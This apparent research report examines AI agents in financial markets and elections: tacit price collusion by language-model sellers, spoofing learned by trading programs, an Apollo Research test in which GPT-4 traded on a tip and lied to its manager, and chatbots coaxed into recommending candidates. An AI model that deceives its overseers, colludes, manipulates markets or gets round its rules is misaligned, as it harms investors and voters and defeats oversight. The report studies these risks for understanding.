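Unlike Q-learning programs, language models start with training on a great deal of text about competition, cartels and price wars. Fish and colleagues tested them as sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) and found that they also kept prices above the competitive level. Changing the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, but they stayed above that level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues interpret this work as showing that language models may settle on high prices faster than Q-learning programs do.

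Keppo and colleagues then tested whether the effect would persist if the sellers differed from one another, as real companies do. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, and told some to maximise profit over a long period (the "patient" agents) and others over a short one.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
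| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one based on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened the effect, and adding a fifth seller almost removed it. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. The agents had not been told to collude, but the patient ones often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. The main findings held with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and the agents also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion.

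High prices alone don't show that the agents were threatening each other. Tran and Yu tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing what its rival charged in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that punishes price cuts should lower its own price there but keep it at 1.81 in the original.

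Of nine language models that set prices without special training or an instruction to punish, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, which it did by matching them in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Other models often charged high prices because they anchored on numbers in their instructions, and changing the currency unit changed how collusive they looked.

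The models' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated. A company or regulator that searched an agent's notes for talk of cartels would therefore accuse some harmless agents, and could miss harmful ones that wrote nothing suspicious.

### What training adds

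Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, and the pricing the models learned depended on the rival they trained against. Models that trained against copies of themselves learned to set prices a fixed amount above cost, which kept prices near the competitive level. Models that trained against a program that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, because the program matched every cut and left them worse off. Models that trained against a rival that habitually undercut them learned to match its cuts.

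The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The models trained against the copying program and those trained against the cheater both earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But only the models trained against the cheater responded to a price cut, and their response made a 10% cut unprofitable in just four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5% remained profitable. None of the models learned to use the costly price war that would have stopped the cheater, because they hardly ever tried it.

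These models had at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. A larger model might try more strategies. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to support a cartel as a side effect of learning to cope with a difficult rival, and that its owner could not detect this by looking at prices.

As traders, the language models did not collude in Tran and Yu's sense, because none responded to a rival that traded more aggressively unless it had been told to punish. Models without special training earned profits at or below the competitive level. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the trading tests, traded almost exactly as competitive theory predicts. One small model trained against copies of itself did earn about 15% more than the competitive profit in one version of the market, roughly what a cartel would earn. But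 it had only learned to always order exactly the asset's value, and it did the same when it had no rival. When the researchers let one smaller model send messages, it proposed acting together in about 80% of them, but it never punished a rival that didn't cooperate. Two models did punish cheating when told to. Instructing trading agents to enforce a cartel may therefore work where training or experience would not.

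### Agents that all sell at once

Trading agents can also do harm by making the same mistake at the same time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents based on language models. None of the designs could halt trading without waiting for the model to respond, and none both recorded where a piece of news came from and checked it against other sources. Seven of the teams had released their code, and none of it had limits on losses or position size that were enforced outside the model.

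In one test, three recent language models each sold everything they held when shown a fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, one such headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large shares did not start in any of the 300 runs with a headline. In a separate test with no fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

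In the headline test the agents were victims of someone else's manipulation, and in the other they were only trying to avoid losses, so neither test involved agents that set out to manipulate anything. The crash in the headline test was so severe partly because each agent sold its whole position in one order and the orders all arrived at about the same time. Real agents with different owners, instructions and news sources would spread their sales out more. But many owners copy the same few designs, and Wang and Saxena report that customers of the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

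### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Colluding programs can take advantage of other traders without misleading them, but a spoofer misleads them by placing orders it intends to cancel, so that they misjudge supply or demand. Takanobu Mizuta's *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020) describes a program that learned in an artificial market that manipulation was its best strategy, although its builder had not intended this. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues, works out the conditions under which a program that quotes buying and selling prices would learn to spoof. Data from the Nasdaq exchange suggested that these conditions exist in real markets.

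These programs learned to manipulate the market because it was profitable, and nothing in their training penalized it enough to change that. They did not intend to deceive anyone, just as the Q-learning speculators did not intend to collude. A developer could add a penalty for spoofing, but only for the forms of it that the developer had thought of.

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Apollo Research, 2023) came closer to testing whether a model would decide to break the rules. The researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at an imaginary company that badly needed better results. The model received a tip about a coming merger and had been told that its managers did not allow trading on inside information. In many runs it traded on the tip anyway and gave its manager a false explanation. The researchers had not told it to do either, but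 they had designed the situation to be tempting.

Apollo's researchers later used the same scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3, which also hid the real reason for the trade in some runs. Both models are now old, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is among current systems. The misconduct was also minor. Trading on a tip and lying to a manager is much easier than moving a market without being caught.

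### From the toy market to a real one

In most of these experiments, only a few programs compete. Dou and colleagues varied the number of speculators from two to nine and found that collusion generally weakened as the number grew. A popular share has far more traders than that, although only a few firms may have good information about a particular option. For evidence from outside the laboratory, Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing programs raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

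The similarity of the programs also matters. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that all their speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. They argue that real firms might also stay with similar, basic programs, because if one firm improved its program, the others would improve theirs until nobody made much profit. Trading firms have not shown such restraint in the past. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how they all pay for ever faster equipment, even though they would jointly earn more if none of them did. Similarity is more likely to come from many firms buying the same AI model.

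Learning time is a greater obstacle for Q-learning. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which would take between about eight months and 1,600 years at one trade per second, day and night. A firm can train its program in a simulation, but the program then learns to deal with simulated rivals, and Tran and Yu's results suggest it may behave quite differently against real ones. Language models need much less time. Keppo and colleagues' agents settled on high prices within 1,000 periods.

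The simulated speculators also have unlimited capital, so they can lose money for millions of periods without going bankrupt, and they pay no fees. Many studies of language-model traders have similar gaps. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies in which agents made trades and received the results, and found that only 47 reported trading costs. A firm's exchange, broker and computing costs could wipe out an extra profit of 10%.

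Finally, no one looks for misconduct in the simulated markets. Exchanges and regulators can watch for spoofing by checking cancelled orders, but tacit collusion leaves no such record, and no one can tell from prices alone whether programs are punishing each other. Tran and Yu's test can detect this punishment, but it requires a copy of the market and of every agent in it, which no regulator has. An inspector could test the programs in a replica of the market if the owners handed them over.

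Simple rules may be more useful than understanding each program. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, but could not trade at a loss, allocated goods almost as efficiently as human traders. The loss limits in Wang and Saxena's simulation also worked without the agents having to become more capable.

### What follows for a capable manipulator

None of these experiments gave a capable AI the job of manipulating a market while an exchange tried to catch it. They mostly show what happens when programs of limited ability trade for profit, so they are better evidence about accidental harm than about deliberate manipulation.

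These studies do give some idea of what a plot could gain. Tacit collusion fits the claim that financial harm can go unnoticed, since prices look normal and there are no messages to find. But the extra profit in Dou and colleagues' market was about a tenth, which would make a trading firm somewhat richer without giving it control over anything. Other investors would get slightly worse prices for years, but once regulators found the cause, they could stop the losses by changing or banning the programs.

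Unlike the Q-learning programs, a capable AI could read about spoofing instead of discovering it by chance, and its owner could tell it to punish rivals. If several firms used copies of the same model, the copies might behave alike without communicating. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that different rivals would often spoil such a scheme, but they tested agents trying to make a profit, and an agent trying to cause a crash could accept a loss.

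Causing a crash might not require much skill. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the attacker needed only one false headline, and the trading agents' reactions to it caused the crash.

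## Market shocks caused by false news and manipulative orders

False headlines and orders that traders never meant to fill have moved real markets as well as simulated ones. In four American cases between 2010 and 2025, share prices moved by 0.3% to 6% or more within minutes, and the moves mostly reversed within half an hour. AI probably played a part in only one of these cases. The other three show what people could already do with a social media account or a home computer, and an AI agent could use either.

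### The crash of 6 May 2010

American shares were already falling on May 6, 2010, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 3.9% below the previous day's close. Five minutes later it had dropped another 573 points and was down 9.16%. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Mary Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave Congress these figures in her *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. Some shares fell much further than the index. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, and one share that opened above $40 traded at a penny before closing above $40 again.

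The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the crash to one large trader, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The trader wanted to protect an existing shareholding by selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. An algorithm sold them at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next, or 4,500 if panic raised the volume to 50,000.

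The fall spread to shares because many traders sell shares as soon as futures become cheaper. Schapiro reported that some firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn. Investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a chosen price, probably made the fall worse, because many of them accept any price. With the real buyers gone, some orders reached "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy at a penny that dealers never expected anyone to accept.

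### Five years to charge a spoofer

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing the E-mini market for more than five years, including on the day of the crash.

According to the complaint, Sarao had adapted an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price level above the last. The program kept moving them so that they stayed at least three or four levels above the lowest offer. If that offer was 1,150.00, for example, his orders might start at 1,150.75. Other traders could see the orders and conclude that prices were about to fall, but nobody was likely to buy at those prices. Once the price dropped, he could buy cheaply, cancel the large orders and sell after the price recovered. On 6 May 2010 the program ran continuously for more than two hours before the plunge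 and added nearly $200 million of selling pressure.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally between January 2009 and April 2014, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail because he had given the government "extraordinary cooperation" in finding other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

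It is less clear how much Sarao contributed to the crash. The CFTC alleged only that he contributed to the conditions that led to it, and the Justice Department's summary of his admissions doesn't mention the crash. CME Group (2015), which owns the exchange he traded on, responded that, according to its own analysis and the regulators', the futures market did not cause the crash. CME had an interest in defending its market, but by the CFTC's count, Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days, and if his orders had been enough to crash the market, it should have crashed far more often.

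The delay in detection is easier to establish. Sarao's manipulation began no later than January 2009, but regulators did not allege until April 2015 that manipulation had played any part in the crash, according to Fortune (2015). The regulators had plenty of data, including records of more than 17 million share trades from the hour of the crash. Even so, a whistleblower prompted the cases, according to Hagens Berman, the whistleblower's law firm.

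### Three false reports

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m., according to KQED. Within three minutes the S&P 500 had lost $136.5 billion in value (Reuters, *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*). Oil prices and government bond yields also fell briefly (Associated Press, 2013). AP announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false. *Tweeting Triggers Turmoil* (2013), a news story reposted on a blog, puts the Dow's low at 1:10 and its full recovery at 1:17.

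A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. One Syrian pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016, but two other suspects were still at large when prosecutors indicted them in 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018).

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion at the Pentagon. The Russian state outlet RT and an account that falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News repeated the claim, according to Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. Experts thought that AI had probably generated the picture. One of them, Nick Waters of the investigations group Bellingcat, noted that the fence blended into the crowd barriers, according to Michigan Public (2023).

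The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. as a fake AI-generated photo of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called this possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market. The index was positive again by 10:11, according to Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023). Snopes wrote only that the photo may have caused the dip, which is sensible caution because a fall of 0.3% can easily happen on an ordinary morning.

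The false report of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. President Trump's new tariffs had caused several days of heavy losses, and an interviewer asked his economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide. Posts on X misreported this as Trump considering a pause for every country except China. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traced the earliest post, at about 10:11 a.m., to an account with just over 1,100 followers. An account with more than 850,000 followers soon repeated it.

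A presenter on the business channel CNBC read the headline aloud at about 10:15 and said the channel would try to find its source. By 10:18 an employee had put it on the screen, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters sent it out at 10:20, citing CNBC. This timeline comes from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

American shares gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 and had lost more than $2.2 trillion of it by 10:40, according to The Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market*. The Journal puts the rise in the S&P 500 at nearly 6%, while Fortune (2025) puts it at more than 7%. The rise began about three minutes before the earliest post NPR found, so the post probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A rumour may already have been circulating privately, since the account's owner claimed to have heard the news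 from "trading desks", or prices may have been rising for some other reason.

| Event | Trigger | Size | Time to low or peak | Time to recover | Who lost | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Large automated sale of futures, perhaps helped by spoofing | Dow down 5.5% in the plunge, 9.2% from the previous close | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes for most of the plunge | People who sold in the plunge and whose trades stood | None known; conventional trading programs |
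| April 2013 | Tweet from a hacked AP account | Dow down 1% | 3 minutes | 7 minutes | People who sold in the dip | None known |
| May 2023 | Fake picture of an explosion | S&P 500 down 0.3% | A few minutes | About 10 minutes or less | People who sold in the dip | Probably made the picture |
| April 2025 | Misreported interview | S&P 500 up 6% or more | 10 minutes | 22 minutes for most of the rise | People who bought near the peak | None known; human error |

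For the three false reports, the entries on who lost are inferred from the direction the price moved, assuming that the person did not immediately reverse the trade.

The case that probably involved AI had the smallest effect. The most effective false reports were each a sentence long, and anybody could have written them. They worked because a trusted outlet appeared to have reported them, and in 2025 also because investors badly wanted good news. An AI's ability to write convincing text would therefore add little to the danger by itself. The AI would be more dangerous if it could break into a news agency's account, or spend years building an account that traders trust.

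### Halts, price limits and cancelled trades

A trading halt gives people time to check the news and gives buyers time to return. In 2010, a fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger the market-wide halt, but CME's system automatically stopped trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. According to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the company's chairman, this happened at 2:45:28 p.m., after the price had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second.

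The E-mini then stopped falling, while shares kept falling for more than a minute. CME Group credits the pause with helping the recovery. The timing supports this claim, although the company has an interest in promoting its own product. The pause was also limited because it covered only one of two closely linked markets.

Soon after the crash, the exchanges proposed a five-minute pause for individual shares in the S&P 500, according to the SEC. They later adopted price limits, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large shares during most of the day, it works like this:

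1. The system calculates the share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. Exchanges refuse any trade more than 5% above or below that average.
3. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.
4. The exchange reopens trading with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price.

This should prevent a $40 share from suddenly trading at a penny, but it protects much less against false news. The dips of 2013 and 2023 were far too small to reach such limits, and a share can rise 6% over ten minutes without reaching them, because the average used to set them rises too.

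Exchanges can cancel trades that have already happened. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, they agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the share's last price at or before 2:40. For a share that had last traded at $40, that meant any trade at $16 or less, or at $64 or more. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, some made at a penny and others at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

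### Prices recover, but some losses remain

If a stop-loss order sold that $40 share at $17, the trade stood because the fall was just inside the 60% line. The seller lost $23 a share, even if the price returned to $40 two minutes later. Sales at Procter & Gamble's lowest price also stood, because the stock had fallen only 37%, and in both cases the buyers gained what the sellers lost.

FOW reports that about 2 billion shares traded in those 20 minutes, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 prices. So at most about 40 million shares, a small part of the market, traded outside that range, but some of the people who sold them could have lost a large part of their savings.

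Cancelling trades can also create losses. If a trader buys a share at $10 and resells it at $30, the exchange might cancel the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then have to buy another share, perhaps at $40, to deliver to the buyer. This is one reason for exchanges to cancel only extreme trades.

The headline figures for the false reports are a poor measure of the damage. The $136.5 billion that the S&P 500 lost in 2013 is the fall in price applied to every share in the index, including those nobody sold. The same is true of the $2.4 trillion in 2025. Investors who did nothing for half an hour lost almost nothing. The losses fell on people who traded during the swing, and the cancellation rule used in 2010 would not have helped them, because it covers wildly wrong prices, not ordinary prices based on false information.

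Recovering money from a manipulator can be slow too. In December 2023, seven years after Sarao pleaded guilty, the court issued a preliminary order for him to forfeit $570,557.

### What authorities say about AI in trading

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned about AI models that behave alike. So have the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), which summarizes their work, they expect AI to make markets more efficient and easier to monitor, but worry that it could spread bad decisions quickly and leave many firms dependent on the same suppliers.

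The Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena. They also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

Seven members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman on 23 June 2026 about brokers that let customers hand their trading to AI agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had studied herding, in which agents trained on similar data buy or sell together. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented information, planted instructions or social media rumours. They pointed out that brokers disclaim, in their own disclosures, any supervision or auditing of the agents. They asked for answers by 31 July.

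The letter cites no case in which agents have moved a market together, so it is evidence of concern rather than harm. But the question about rumours is reasonable after April 2025. Wang and Saxena also showed their three language models the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000, and all three sold everything. Human investors believed it too, so the models may be no easier to fool than people. The greater danger is that many agents would sell at once, as in the simulated crash, before anyone could deny the news.

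### Whether quick reversals are reassuring

All four shocks largely reversed within half an hour, which is strong evidence against the idea that one false headline could do lasting damage to a stock market. Traders who know the truth can make money by pushing the price back, and the truth was easy to establish in these cases. AP took five minutes to disown its tweet, and the White House could deny that it was considering a tariff pause.

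However, these cases are well known because each involved a sudden jump or drop in prices, and slower manipulation can happen without one. Sarao distorted prices on hundreds of days when nothing remarkable happened. Tacit collusion between trading programs could also go unnoticed.

Sarao's case also suggests a limit to what a hidden manipulator can achieve. He made millions of dollars but gained no lasting control over the price or the companies in the index. Someone who kept a price far from its true value for months would have to keep spending money to do it, and would give other traders a reason to investigate. An AI could avoid some of that attention by taking small amounts from many markets at once. This might make its owner very rich, but it would be unlikely to cause a crisis.

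A false rumour about a bank could be more dangerous than any of the four false or misleading signals described here. The bank can deny it is in trouble, but customers would expect a denial either way. If enough of them withdraw their money, the bank may have to sell assets at a loss, which can make the rumour true before anyone disproves it.

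## What AI has done in real elections

Influence on an election is harder to see than the effect of a false report on share prices, which can move within minutes. Voters make up their minds over months and for many reasons. In the American elections of 2024 and 2026, people used AI to make advertisements, fake recordings and false news stories, but there is no clear sign that any of this changed a result. Most of the covert campaigns that investigators caught had trouble finding an audience. Chatbots already have one, and in 2026 they sometimes gave voters the wrong deadlines or repeated Russian propaganda.

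### The elections of 2024

Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, voters received automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The calls urged them not to write his name on the ballot and to "save your vote" for the general election. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, described the calls as the first known attempt to use a cloned voice to deter American voters on a significant scale.

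The flood of such fakes that many people expected before the November election didn't come. By October, the Atlantic Council (2024) had concluded that people treated most deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) more like memes than credible evidence. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation that year, and most of the people spreading it still used staged or misrepresented pictures. People can make these without AI, for example by putting a false caption on a real photograph.

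Foreign governments and their contractors had no more success. OpenAI rates the influence operations it finds on a six-point scale from the Brookings Institution. A category 2 operation is active on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real people have picked up or widely shared its content. None of the operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated higher than category 2, according to The Decoder. In August, OpenAI also gave a category 2 rating to Storm-2035, an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to write for five websites posing as news outlets. Most of its social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*.

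Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said that AI helps them write more and translate better but doesn't help with their main challenge, distribution, according to Michigan Public. OpenAI has an interest in playing down the harm its product does, but this claim is relatively easy to check because anyone can count the likes on a public post. A greater weakness of the 2024 evidence is that it covers only detected operations, and the Atlantic Council thought there were almost certainly others.

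### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The US elections of 3 November 2026, for Congress and many state offices, were the first in which AI-made political ads appeared regularly on screen. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that has tracked political advertising since 2010, found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign. In May 2026, the group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* put the figure at $19.7 million. By the last weekend before the vote, the group had identified nearly 300 such ads, which had cost more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

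That is still a modest part of American campaign spending. Figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) imply that Senate races alone accounted for about $960 million of advertising between 8 September and 11 October.

The ads ranged from obvious jokes to realistic fakes. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with other politicians in ancient Greek dress, plotting to take over the state. Another showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". An ad against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon. Only 27% of the ads found by 11 October carried a notice that AI had helped make them, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

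KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. El-Sayed and Talarico both won. Political strategists told NPR, whose report KPBS carried, that the ads had not moved voters in any memorable way. One of them, the Democrat Basil Smikle, thought many were too absurd. A Texan programmer remembered only thinking that the AI ads he saw were fake.

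The absurdity of these ads may partly reflect how researchers found them. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the team followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for pictures that looked artificial. It describes its total as an undercount. Both researchers and voters would probably have missed an ad that used AI subtly and carried no disclaimer. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), written by members of the team, says that some ads used AI only to improve the visuals and don't necessarily look different from older ads.

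AI's clearest advantage was its low cost. A scene that once cost about $2 million to film can now cost about $200,000, according to an ad maker's estimate reported by IBTimes UK. A campaign could use the savings to show the ad to more people, so AI may help a candidate even if the ad is no more persuasive than one made without AI.

### Foreign campaigns that borrowed an audience

American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and other countries had tried to influence voters in 2026, though the efforts appeared minimal overall. CNA reports that Graphika, a social network analysis company, found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from one another. In early October the Russian operation Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time. It used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts, which over 1,000 automated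 accounts promoted. These figures give little indication of how many voters read the posts.

An Iranian-linked operation got further by placing its work in real publications. OpenAI described the campaign, which it named Bogus Bylines, on 8 October 2026. The operators invented seven Western journalists and worked in roughly this way, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*:

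1. They gave ChatGPT an article in English and asked it to check the draft against a publication's submission rules.
2. They approved its suggested changes.
3. They asked it for an email offering the article to the editor.
4. They repeated the process with other outlets.

About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or reprinted nearly 100 of the articles. One reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check who the writer was.

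OpenAI put Bogus Bylines in category 4, two steps above Storm-2035. It put Dark Clark, a Russian operation, in category 5, the highest rating it has ever given, according to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*. Dark Clark ran a research center in Latin America and hired local staff, who probably didn't know whom they were working for. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. OpenAI said both operations resembled sophisticated ones from before AI, with AI used for some of the work. Both reached more people than the 2024 operations because they used editors and employees whom readers had reason to trust, a method spies could use long before ChatGPT.

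Neither the Iranian campaign nor Dark Clark is good evidence about the midterms. Most of the Iranian articles dealt with the war between the United States and Iran, and Dark Clark worked on countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It is unclear who ran the Iranian campaign. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* blames the Iranian government. But according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI could not establish that and said the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire. The campaign's earliest article dates from July 2025, so it had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI exposed it.

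### A fake accusation in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student accused Talarico of sexual misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar story about Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election.

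The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several AI tools about the accusation. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview that Google shows above its search results all repeated it. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it.

Chatbots that search the web are vulnerable to this because of what researchers call a data void. When a lie is new, a search finds almost nothing else on the subject. Once journalists publish a rebuttal, the chatbot finds that too. The news agency AFP repeated the test after fact-checkers had debunked the video, and the tools then cited the fact-checkers, according to Arab News. Google and Microsoft said their systems had corrected themselves as more information appeared.

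Jessica Brandt, a former intelligence official, concluded in the Council's article that AI had become a way of distributing propaganda as well as making it, which goes slightly further than this evidence supports. NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse, and a voter would be unlikely to ask that without having already heard the rumour. The chatbots' main effect was probably to make the story more believable to people who checked it. That could still do harm, since these were people careful enough to check, but nobody has published a count of how many asked.

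Storm-1516 had tried the same thing in Moldova. In August 2025, shortly before the parliamentary election, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but six of the ten repeated the claim as fact. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* traces the story to the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish in bulk for AI systems to pick up. This makes the Moldovan case better evidence than the Texan one that propagandists deliberately write for chatbots. But in both cases the questions came from researchers, so neither shows that voters received the false answers.

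### How many voters ask chatbots

Estimates of how many Americans have used AI for election information vary widely. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five said they had used AI tools to look for it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that only 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The wording may explain much of the gap. "AI tools" could include the summaries above search results, which many people read without meaning to consult an AI, and the first survey was apparently not limited to a single election.

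Bode and Groome also describe research by Jonathan Nagler, who examined questions people asked Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the questions were political, depending on the dataset, and people asked for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote.

Some voters do ask AI for advice, though. Before a school board election, David Rand, a senior author on the chatbot persuasion experiments, gave an AI an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that friends who followed local politics endorsed his choices, but warned that AI tends to mirror its user's biases.

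Users can easily get around chatbots' rules against recommending candidates. NPR asked five chatbots about elections in New York, and at first all five declined to say whom to vote for. When the reporters claimed to be in a hurry, every one except Gemini listed candidates who matched the user's stated politics, according to KJZZ's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The campaign group Ekō reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI had recommended candidates and given false or misleading information before Brazil's 2026 elections. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says this broke Brazilian electoral law but gives no evidence that it affected the vote.

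### Why the error rates disagree

Several groups measured how often chatbots got election questions wrong in 2026, and their headline figures run from about 5% to 90%.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. The Brennan Center gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines and fraudulent ballots to see whether they would agree. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, published one study in May and another just before the vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue report (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), tested six chatbots on questions about voting in ten states.

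| Study | Subject of the questions | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG | All election topics | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG | All election topics | A clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
| IFPG | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
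| De la Fuente and colleagues, in English | How to vote | The same, or an incomplete answer | 29% |
| Brennan Center | False claims of election fraud | A factual error | About 33% |
| Brennan Center | False claims of election fraud | An inaccuracy or bad citation | 50% |
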